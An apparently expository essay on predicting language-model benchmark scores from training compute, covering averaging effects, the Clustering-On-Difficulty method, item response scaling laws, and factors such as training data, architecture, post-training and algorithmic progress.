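A benchmark score is the average of exp(−L) over all questions, where L is the loss on a question's answer. The derivation of the exponential form instead applies a power law to the average loss and then takes the exponential. Because the exponential function curves upward, the mean of exp(−L) is larger than exp(−mean L) unless every question has the same loss (Jensen's inequality).

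In the example, the two halves have losses of 0.1 and 2 at C = 100. The mean loss is 1.05, and exp(−1.05) is 35%, but the benchmark score is 52%. The gap is 33 points at C = 10 and only 0.4 points at C = 10,000, so a developer can't measure it once and apply the same correction at every scale.

OpenAI avoided the gap in its GPT-4 forecast by predicting the mean of the log pass rates, which is minus the mean loss. In the example, the mean loss is exactly 10.5·C^(−0.5), so a curve fitted to it at C = 1 and C = 10 would be right at every scale. However, exponentiating that forecast at C = 100 gives 35%, while the real score is 52%, and correcting the difference requires knowing how widely the losses vary. The mean of the logs is also hard to measure, because the hardest questions dominate it and, at C = 1, the model solves a hard question only about twice in a billion attempts. OpenAI reduced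 both issues by grouping problems of similar difficulty and keeping only those that every model had solved at least once.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* cites OpenAI's formula as its motivation but applies it to a different quantity, the log of the benchmark's mean pass rate. Krajewski and colleagues' main formula and Hu and colleagues' benchmark-level fit also model this quantity. This is useful because it forecasts the number that developers publish. But even if every question's loss follows a power law, the log of the mean pass rate on a mixed benchmark need not follow one.

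### An error in the correction term

Xu and colleagues derive a theorem for the exponential form that includes a term for the averaging gap, but the printed term is wrong. Their proof uses a lemma that the ordinary mean of any set of positive numbers exceeds the geometric mean by roughly the variance divided by twice the mean. Here the numbers are the pass rates, so the term should use the mean and variance of the pass rates, but the theorem uses those of the losses.

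Two questions with losses of 1 and 3 have pass rates of 36.8% and 5.0%, which average 20.9%. The pass rate at their mean loss is exp(−2), or 13.5%, so the true gap is 0.073. The lemma's version approximates this fairly well, at 0.061. The printed term gives 0.25, more than three times the true gap. For losses of 10 and 30, it gives 2.5, which would add 250 percentage points to a score that is practically zero. A correct approximation based on the losses is exp(−mean loss) times half their variance, which gives 0.068 for losses of 1 and 3.

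The mistake does not affect their forecasts, because the formula they fit omits the correction. Their reason for grouping similar questions also still holds. With losses of 1 and 1.2 instead of 1 and 3, the true gap shrinks from 7.3 percentage points to 0.2, so within a group of similar questions the gap is small enough for a developer to ignore.

### What shape does the average take?

The spread of difficulty can change the kind of curve a benchmark follows. Suppose that all questions share the exponent b, but that a varies from question to question with an average of m. Suppose also that large values of a are rarer than small ones, with the number of questions falling by the same factor for each equal step up in a. The average score is then

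y = 1/(1 + m·C^(−b))

This is exactly the logistic curve, the usual rival of the exponential form. The choice between them matters a great deal for a forecast because the logistic curve predicts much faster gains from the same low scores. A developer could therefore accept the whole derivation of the exponential form for single questions and still be right to fit a logistic curve to the benchmark.

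Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved a related result about repeated attempts in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* If a model solves a question with probability p on each try, the chance that it fails k times in a row is (1−p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. But earlier researchers had found that minus the log of a benchmark's average success rate within k tries falls much more slowly, as a power law in k.

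A simple case shows how both can be true. If the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share still unsolved after k attempts averages 1/(k+1), or 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. A question with a 50% success rate has only a 0.1% chance of remaining unsolved after 10 attempts. Nearly all the remaining questions therefore have tiny success rates, and some always need more attempts than the model has had.

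Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the power law appears if, and under mild conditions only if, the distribution of success rates follows a power law near zero. If the density of questions with success rate p is proportional to p^(β−1) near p = 0, then the negative log of the average success rate after k attempts falls as k^(−β) for large k. With β = 0.3, so many questions are nearly impossible that making ten times as many attempts only halves the unsolved share.

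They checked this on Pythia models attempting 128 MATH problems, and on leading models that other researchers had tried to trick into answering 159 harmful prompts. On single problems and prompts, minus the log of the success rate fell exponentially, as the calculation predicts, and in most cases the average followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose average fell faster than any power law. The researchers attribute this to the attacks eventually succeeding on every prompt, which left no tail of nearly impossible ones.

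The distribution of single-attempt success rates also helps with forecasting. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the power law's exponent by fitting a distribution to these rates instead of fitting a line to the averages. On simulated data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error by a factor of about ten.

These results concern the number of attempts. For training compute, the researchers only hypothesize that pretraining loss is a sum of many parts that fall at different rates, with a clean power law appearing only once models are large enough for one part to dominate. That would justify the common practice of leaving the smallest models out of a fit. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) connects training with repeated attempts in a simplified linear model where question difficulties follow a long-tailed distribution. It suggests that training changes how many hard questions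 remain, so a distribution measured on a small model may not hold for a larger one.

### Clustering-On-Difficulty, step by step

Xu and colleagues designed Clustering-On-Difficulty (COD) to avoid fitting one curve to a mixture. On BBH, the set of difficult reasoning tasks, they plotted accuracy against compute for three groups of similar questions and found very different curves. COD finds such groups automatically:

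1. Each small model attempts every question 100 times. The researchers average its pass rate with those of the checkpoints just before and after it.
2. They write each question's pass rates as a list, from the smallest model to the largest, and call this list its difficulty vector. Two questions have similar vectors if models start to solve them at about the same scale and improve on them at about the same speed.
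3. They set aside the questions that no small model ever solved.
4. They group questions whose vectors lie close together, using an adapted version of MeanShift, an algorithm that looks for dense regions of points and does not need to know the number of groups in advance. After each round, the adapted version releases any question too far from the centre of its group and breaks up any group with fewer than 10 questions. It then tries again with the leftovers until nothing changes.
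5. They fit the exponential form, with a guess floor and a ceiling term, to the average accuracy of each group.
6. They keep only groups with a > 1, b > 0.1 and c between 0 and 1. A small a or b suggests that compute hardly helps, and a large c implies a very low ceiling. The questions in the remaining groups form the "predictable subset".
7. They extend each group's curve to the target model's compute and average the forecasts, weighting each group by its number of questions.
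8. They convert the forecast for the subset into a score for the full benchmark. To do this, they plot each small model's accuracy on the subset against its accuracy on the whole benchmark and draw a smooth curve, called a spline, through the points. The spline must also pass through 0% on both and 100% on both.

A sum of several curves can slow down and speed up again, which a single exponential cannot do. On BBH, COD's combined curve followed the small models' scores through several such changes, while the single exponential fitted them poorly.

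The share of a benchmark that the method can use varies widely. The predictable subset contained 94% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and 53% of those in BBH, where about a third of the questions did not fit into any group. Many of the hardest MATH questions, on which the small models scored near zero, also fell outside the subset.

The filter in step 6 helps on average. Removing it raised the mean error from 1.55 to 2.61 points, mostly because the error on BBH rose from 0.5 to 5.3. But on MATH, MMLU-Pro and the programming benchmark MBPP, the forecasts were slightly better without the filter. Relaxing the limit on a or b alone made almost no difference.

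Xu and colleagues write that they kept the target's results out of the clustering, but an appendix describes difficulty vectors with nine numbers, even though there were only eight small models. The nine may just be a slip in the calculation of the maximum group size, where it appears. If the ninth number were the target's own pass rate, the groups would contain information about the result being predicted.

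### The last step needs outside help

The earlier example with easy and hard halves shows why step 8 needs the most care. Suppose the developer has only the models at C = 1 and C = 10. The larger model solves a hard question 0.18% of the time, so about 84% of the hard questions would show no success in 100 attempts, and the predictable subset would consist mainly of the easy half. The exponential form exactly forecasts the easy half's accuracy of 90% at C = 100.

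The developer then has to convert 90% on the easy half into a score for the whole benchmark. For the small models, 37% on the easy half corresponds to 18% overall, and 73% corresponds to 37%. The only other known point is 100% on both. A straight line between the last two points predicts 78% for the target, but the true score is 52%. A smooth spline would fall below that line, although the small models' scores do not determine how far.

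Xu and colleagues fill this hole with Qwen2-72B, the open model from another company, which they add to the plot in step 8 and call an anchor. In the example, a released model that scored 90% on the easy half and 52% overall would supply the missing point. This assumes that subset and full-benchmark scores are related in about the same way for models from different developers. The assumption is weaker than expecting the two companies' models to get the same scores, and the results suggest that it worked in this case.

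### COD's results

The table gives errors in percentage points for the 70-billion-parameter target. The "groups only" version clusters the questions with k-means and averages the groups' forecasts without the spline.

| Benchmark | COD with the outside model | COD without it | Groups only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.68 | 3.10 | 4.70 |
| MATH | 0.79 | 3.99 | 0.50 |
| BBH | 0.47 | 0.97 | 2.91 |
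| TriviaQA | 1.97 | 2.38 | 1.98 |
| MBPP | 2.42 | 1.59 | 0.89 |
| AGIEval | 1.64 | 4.98 | 5.26 |
| DROP | 1.05 | 2.86 | 1.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1.39 | 1.32 | 0.57 |
| Mean error | 1.55 | 2.65 | 2.24 |
| Largest error | 2.68 | 4.98 | 5.26 |

The single exponential had a mean error of 3.10 points. The complete method had half that and was more accurate on six of the eight benchmarks. Its largest error was also less than half the single exponential's, which may matter more than the average to a developer who wants to avoid a bad surprise on any one benchmark.

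Most of the gain came from the outside model, Qwen2-72B. Without it, COD's mean error was 2.65 points, only slightly lower than the single exponential's and about the same as guessing that the target would match Qwen2-72B's scores. Adding Qwen2-72B helped most on MATH and AGIEval, which accounted for three quarters of the improvement. But the outside model doesn't fully explain COD's success, since a single exponential that also used Qwen2-72B's scores did no better than one without them. COD benefits more from those scores because it uses them only to relate one part of the benchmark to the whole.

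For this step, a developer needs a model clearly stronger than its own small ones. A developer that is catching up with competitors can download such a model. A leading developer might use its previous flagship, although Xu and colleagues did not test that. If every existing model scores near zero on a benchmark, there may be no useful outside model.

The method also has many settings: the minimum group size, two limits on how far apart a group's questions can be, the three filters and the precision of the spline. Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation, though they found that varying the filters individually changed the results little. The choice of clustering algorithm mattered more. The mean error was 1.55 points with their adapted MeanShift, 2.51 with the original version, 2.82 with an adapted k-means and 3.06 with ordinary k-means, which is no better than fitting one curve. (The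 paper gives a mean of 6.43 for a fifth algorithm, DBSCAN, but DBSCAN's eight errors average 3.4.) All of these figures come from the same target model, so the ranking might differ on another.

In a second test, the researchers continued training all their models on a smaller amount of high-quality text and forecast the largest model's accuracy again, using the same groups. The mean error was 2.18 points, and the largest error, on TriviaQA, was 4.76 points. They also reused the groups for a model with a different architecture, where COD's advantage over the single exponential was smaller.

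COD also works poorly when the target model is small. The even smaller models used to build the groups fail so many questions that the difficulty vectors are mostly zeros, so questions of very different difficulty look alike.

### One curve for every question

Hu and colleagues take grouping to the extreme by fitting a separate curve to each question. This removes the averaging gap completely and doesn't require choosing groups. Over a short extrapolation, these fits mostly predict better than a single curve.

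The noise in each curve becomes a serious problem over longer extrapolations. On the harder HumanEval problem in the earlier table, the three largest models seem to have succeeded 1, 3 and 13 times in 1,600 tries. An exponential curve through the first and last of those results predicts a pass rate of 43% for a model with a hundred times the parameters of the largest one. If the first model had happened to succeed twice instead of once, the prediction would be 28%. Some of these errors cancel when a benchmark has thousands of questions, but the curves for the hardest questions, where successes are rarest, remain the least certain. Pooling successes across similar questions before fitting gives a steadier curve.

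Wu and Lo found that performance on both the easiest and the hardest MMLU questions falls over part of the compute range. Their method, Slice-and-Sandwich, sorts a benchmark's questions into just three groups (easy, medium and hard) and fits one polynomial to the easy group and another to the hard group. It uses a continuous score based on the probability of the right option, and averages the two forecasts to predict the score for the whole benchmark. It then converts that score into accuracy, using the relationship between the two among the small models.

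They report that the method captured the later rise on MMLU and on two BIG-Bench tasks, arithmetic and Persian-language questions. Unlike the exponential form, a polynomial can bend downwards and then upwards. But it has no ceiling, so its forecasts become unreliable far beyond the data. Taking the midpoint between easy and hard questions also assumes that the medium group lies about halfway between them.

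### Item-response scaling laws

School and university examiners have long had to compare people who answered different questions. Their standard tool is item response theory, which gives each test taker an ability θ, and each question a difficulty z and a discrimination d, a measure of how sharply the question separates strong from weak test takers. The probability of a correct answer is

P = σ(d·(θ − z))

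where σ is the logistic function. With d = 1, a test taker whose ability equals the difficulty of the question has a 50% chance. One whose ability is 3 units lower has a 5% chance.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, applied this to models of increasing size. They found that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so that

score = average over all questions of σ(d·(A·log C + B − z))

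Each question has its own logistic curve, and the benchmark score is the average of those curves, so the formula accounts for a mix of easy and hard questions. Once each question's z and d are known from earlier models, a developer has to estimate only A and B for a new model ladder, whereas fitting a separate curve to every question would require thousands of constants.

The researchers used 6,612 checkpoints of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 different mixtures of text, and ten multiple-choice benchmarks with 37,682 questions in total. They used checkpoints from five mixtures to estimate the questions' difficulty and discrimination. For the other twenty, they estimated each model's ability from only 50 questions per benchmark, choosing each question to be the most informative given the current ability estimate. The researchers report a 99.9% reduction in the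 number of questions, but 50 questions on each of ten benchmarks is 500 in total, a 98.7% reduction.

Truong and colleagues also replaced right-or-wrong results with the probability the model gave to the correct option. In a simulation with 100 questions and the same d for every question, these probabilities recovered the difficulties almost perfectly from two test takers, while right-or-wrong results required at least 64.

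To test the forecasts, the researchers fitted the law to the smaller models for each text mixture and predicted which of two mixtures would give the higher accuracy at 1 billion parameters. On three benchmarks, including MMLU, the new law ranked the mixtures about as well as a loss-first forecast of the same probability, even though it used far fewer questions. On four others, including CommonsenseQA, it did better than all the alternatives. On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, they found no useful trend, which they attribute to questions that are too similar in difficulty and discrimination to separate strong models from weak ones. The method needs the same variety among questions that makes a single curve fit a whole benchmark poorly.

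Picking the better of two text mixtures is easier than forecasting a score to within a few points. The predictions in the test were also of the probability of the correct option, which a developer would still have to convert into accuracy. As the paper describes it, some of the models used to estimate the difficulties were as large as the target, so the forecast did not go beyond the scale of the known models.

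The most promising result for hard benchmarks is that ability carries over from easy questions to hard ones. Truong and colleagues split each benchmark into an easier and a harder part, measured ability on the easier part alone, and used it to predict the score curve on the harder part, generally with small errors. They also predicted from ARC-Easy to ARC Challenge, two sets of school science questions on which the models' estimated abilities had a correlation of 0.99. A small model that scores near zero on a hard test could therefore still provide useful information if it is tested on an easier one.

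This works only if we already know how difficult the hard questions are. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their law needs difficulties estimated from earlier models' answers, which limits it to established benchmarks. They also acknowledge that difficulties measured under one test setup may not hold under another. When no existing model can solve a question, there is no data from which grouping or item response theory could estimate its difficulty. The approach in *Hinted Scaling Laws* provides that data by turning the question into easier versions that small models sometimes solve.

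## What does the forecast miss when compute is the only input?

An exponential curve fitted to a model ladder describes the recipe that produced the ladder. Its constants a and b depend on the training text, the architecture, the training settings and the test procedure, none of which appears in the formula. Sorting questions by difficulty doesn't fix this, because each group's curve still has compute as its only input. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones, so a badly tuned ladder will start too low, look too steep and lead to a forecast that is too high.

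### Training text

When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on web pages, math and coding scores stayed at chance even with 6×10^21 FLOP. For text that also included code and mathematics, their fitted constants seem to imply a score of about 40% on GSM8K with the same compute, so scores can differ greatly depending on the training data even when compute is fixed.

On eight of the twelve benchmarks, the models trained on web pages scored more than 10 points above chance, and the exponential form fitted those scores about as well as before. The same form therefore seems to work for different text mixtures, at least where the text teaches the skill, but a developer has to estimate a and b again for each mixture.

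### Model size and amount of text

Two models can use the same compute in different ways, one with more parameters (N) and the other with more training tokens (D). To allow for this, Krajewski and colleagues gave N and D separate terms:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here Q is accuracy. Suppose both exponents are 0.4. A model for which each term equals 0.5 then scores 37%. A second model uses the same compute but has eight times as many tokens per parameter, so it is 2.8 times smaller and is trained on 2.8 times as much text. It scores 34%. A curve that depends only on compute, C, would give both models the same score.

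Krajewski and colleagues tested the formula on the runs with the most compute and on every run with 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio they tried. The average error was 1.8 points on these runs and 0.9 on the runs used in the fit.

If every model has the same number of tokens per parameter, N and D both grow as the square root of C. The formula then reduces to the exponential form only if α and β are equal. Otherwise the term with the smaller exponent gradually dominates, and scores rise more slowly than a single exponential curve predicts.

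### Architecture

A mixture-of-experts model activates only some of its parameters for each token. Training compute depends on the active parameters, so a curve based on compute alone doesn't account for the rest. Xu and colleagues forecast the scores of one such model, with 32 billion active parameters, on seven benchmarks. The exponential fit had a mean error of 3.95 points, compared with 3.11 for COD, which used groups of questions they had built with ordinary models.

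COD's advantage came entirely from AGIEval, where its error was 0.6 points and the exponential's was 7.8. The exponential was closer on four of the other six benchmarks, and its maximum error was smaller, at 7.86 points against COD's 8.11. Xu and colleagues don't specify whether they fitted the exponential to ordinary models or to smaller mixture-of-experts models, so the result doesn't establish how well a curve transfers between architectures.

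Pretraining loss may carry over to new architectures better than compute does as a predictor of scores. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and others that models with the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities, even if their architectures differ, as long as the training text is the same. Xu and colleagues' results on C-Eval and GSM8K are exceptions. Where the finding holds, a developer with a new architecture could keep the old curve from loss to score and refit only the step from compute to loss. In the mixture-of-experts test, the loss-first forecast had a mean error of 3.7 points on the six benchmarks other than GSM8K, slightly below the exponential's 4.1.

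### Models from other developers

Adding another company's large model to a ladder looks like a cheap way to shorten the extrapolation. But adding Qwen2-72B barely changed the mean error of Xu and colleagues' exponential fit. That average hides large changes on individual benchmarks, shown here in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Error without Qwen2-72B | Error with it | Gap between Qwen2-72B and the target |
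|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4.00 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| MATH | 3.86 | 5.75 | 5.06 |
| BBH | 0.64 | 0.93 | 1.59 |
| TriviaQA | 0.68 | 2.25 | 3.57 |
| MBPP | 1.75 | 2.82 | 3.60 |
| AGIEval | 6.00 | 6.42 | 5.96 |
| DROP | 4.11 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.72 | 4.80 | 0.35 |

The extra model improved the forecasts only for GSM8K and DROP, where the two large models happened to score within a point of each other, and made the other six forecasts worse.

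Forecasting another developer's model from one's own curve is harder still. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, fitted a formula to 12 variants of Llama 2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters. It has three inputs: training compute, the length of the prompt, and the context limit, which is the longest text the model was trained to handle. Its compute term is a different saturating curve from the exponential form. They then compared its forecasts with the scores of five other models. The table gives the actual score minus the forecast, in points out of 100:

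| Model | Developer | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | Meta | −0.2 | −3.1 | −2.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Alibaba | +5.7 | +0.8 | −5.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Google | +6.6 | +26.0 | +5.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Google | +6.9 | +5.1 | +1.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Google | +2.4 | −9.9 | −5.4 |

The average error was 1.9 points for Llama-2-70B, which shared a recipe with the fitted models, and 6.8 points for the other four models. The difference in compute from the fitted models doesn't explain this gap. Llama-2-70B used about five times the compute of the largest fitted model, and Gemma-2-9B used less than three times, yet the forecasts for Gemma-2-9B were worse on average. Llama-2-70B was the easiest of the five to forecast, but five models are too few to measure the effect of a shared recipe precisely.

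### Further training and post-training

Many developers end pretraining with a stretch of high-quality text and a falling learning rate. Xu and colleagues did this with all their models, adding about 12% more tokens. Their 70-billion-parameter target gained 4.1 points on average. On an exponential curve with b = 0.37, 12% more compute adds at most 1.6 points, so most of the gain must have come from the change in data and learning rate.

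| Benchmark | Score before | Score after | COD's forecast of the score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.55% | 91.81% | 93.10% |
| MATH | 48.02% | 52.68% | 56.35% |
| BBH | 81.69% | 85.32% | 83.05% |
| TriviaQA | 80.66% | 84.05% | 79.29% |
| MBPP | 68.00% | 73.20% | 72.42% |
| AGIEval | 58.20% | 64.18% | 63.22% |
| DROP | 76.82% | 81.39% | 82.34% |
| MMLU-Pro | 57.28% | 59.34% | 62.11% |

COD's mean error of 2.18 points is good by comparison, since even a perfect forecast of the target's scores before its extra training would have been 4.1 points too low. That accuracy depended on giving the small models the same extra training in the same proportion. On TriviaQA, the forecast was below the target's score before the extra training. Xu and colleagues suggest that the high-quality text helped little on that benchmark, but the target gained 3.4 points on it, so this can only be true of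 the smaller models.

Post-training is a bigger omission. After pretraining, developers train the model on example answers, on people's preferences between answers, and with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Xu and colleagues tested their models without post-training because even a small amount of training on example answers can shift benchmark scores significantly. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted their curves only to pretrained models, and they think post-training may require new terms in the formula. Both sets of curves therefore forecast a model's score before post-training, rather than the score the public sees.

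### Reasoning and repeated attempts

Compute used to answer a question also raises scores, but C includes only training compute. Suppose a model solves a programming problem 10% of the time and gets ten attempts, each checked by a program. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. On an exponential curve with b = 0.37, raising single-attempt accuracy from 10% to 65% would take about 90 times as much training compute. Repeated attempts help less on a benchmark whose questions are mostly either easy or nearly impossible for the model.

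The formula that Krajewski and colleagues print for k attempts has a sign error. It includes the term +α·log C, but their law for one attempt, −log Q = A/C^α, becomes log(−log Q) = log A − α·log C. The version that agrees with it when k = 1 is

log(−log Q) = log A − α·log C + β·log k + δ·log C·log k

More attempts help only if β + δ·log C is negative. δ is also negative, because extra attempts helped larger models more. The misprint may not have affected the forecasts, because a fit to the printed version can return a negative α.

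Their appendix repeats the error in a derivation that has another weakness. It approximates the chance of at least one success in k attempts by kq·exp(−kq), where q is the chance of success on a single attempt. This is a valid lower bound, but when q = 50% and k = 10 it gives 3%, while the true chance is 99.9%. The formula is better read as a pattern in the data than as a consequence of the single-attempt law.

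Reasoning before answering has a similar effect, since a model can use more computation on a hard question by writing a longer chain of thought. Testing a ladder of models with short answers doesn't measure how much each model would gain from reasoning longer, and that gain may well grow with scale.

Forecasts for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, depend on how well the forecaster assumes the agent is set up. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives two forecasts for each of three benchmarks, which cover software engineering, hacking and AI research respectively. The lower forecast assumes an unoptimised agent with no additional computation at test time, and the higher one assumes better tools, prompts and supporting software. For both, the researchers predicted a model's rating in head-to-head comparisons from its release date, then its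 benchmark score from that rating, without using training compute.

### Algorithmic progress

Release dates help predict accuracy because training recipes improve every year. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, improves about sixfold a year. If that gain applied evenly to a benchmark with b = 0.37, it would nearly halve a each year. A model trained a year later with the same compute would then score 62% instead of 40%.

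Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities, although he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The timing of recent gains fits this view. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The speedup began in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning.

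METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess was that AI was speeding up the research. METR warned that the estimate may hold only for tasks that are easy to specify and grade, but most benchmarks consist of such tasks.

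Algorithmic progress also distorts any curve fitted to models released over several years. If a company uses four times as much compute each year and its algorithms become six times as efficient, its effective compute grows 24-fold a year, but the fit attributes all of the improvement to the fourfold growth in C. If the true b is 0.3, the fitted b is 0.69. For a model that scores 40%, the fitted curve would forecast 83% with ten times the compute, but the same recipe at that scale would reach only 63%.

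### Which uses survive

A developer who has settled on a recipe can still use the curve to decide how large a run to pay for, because the small models used to fit the curve and the planned large model share the same training text, architecture, ratio of tokens to parameters, further training and test procedure. If any of these changes, the developer needs to train a new set of small models and refit the curve, or at least train a few to check whether the old curve still holds.

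The curve is also useful for comparing recipes. If two ladders have the same b, the difference in a can be expressed as a multiple of compute. With b = 0.3, halving a has the same effect as using ten times the compute. The comparison assumes that a recipe's advantage in small models persists in large ones, so it is safest for choosing which recipes to test at the next size up.

Compute-only forecasts are least reliable for another laboratory's models. Outsiders rarely know the training recipe and may not know the compute either. Kaplan reports that public compute estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. If b = 0.3 and the estimate is three times the true compute, even the correct curve would forecast 69% for a model that scores 60%.
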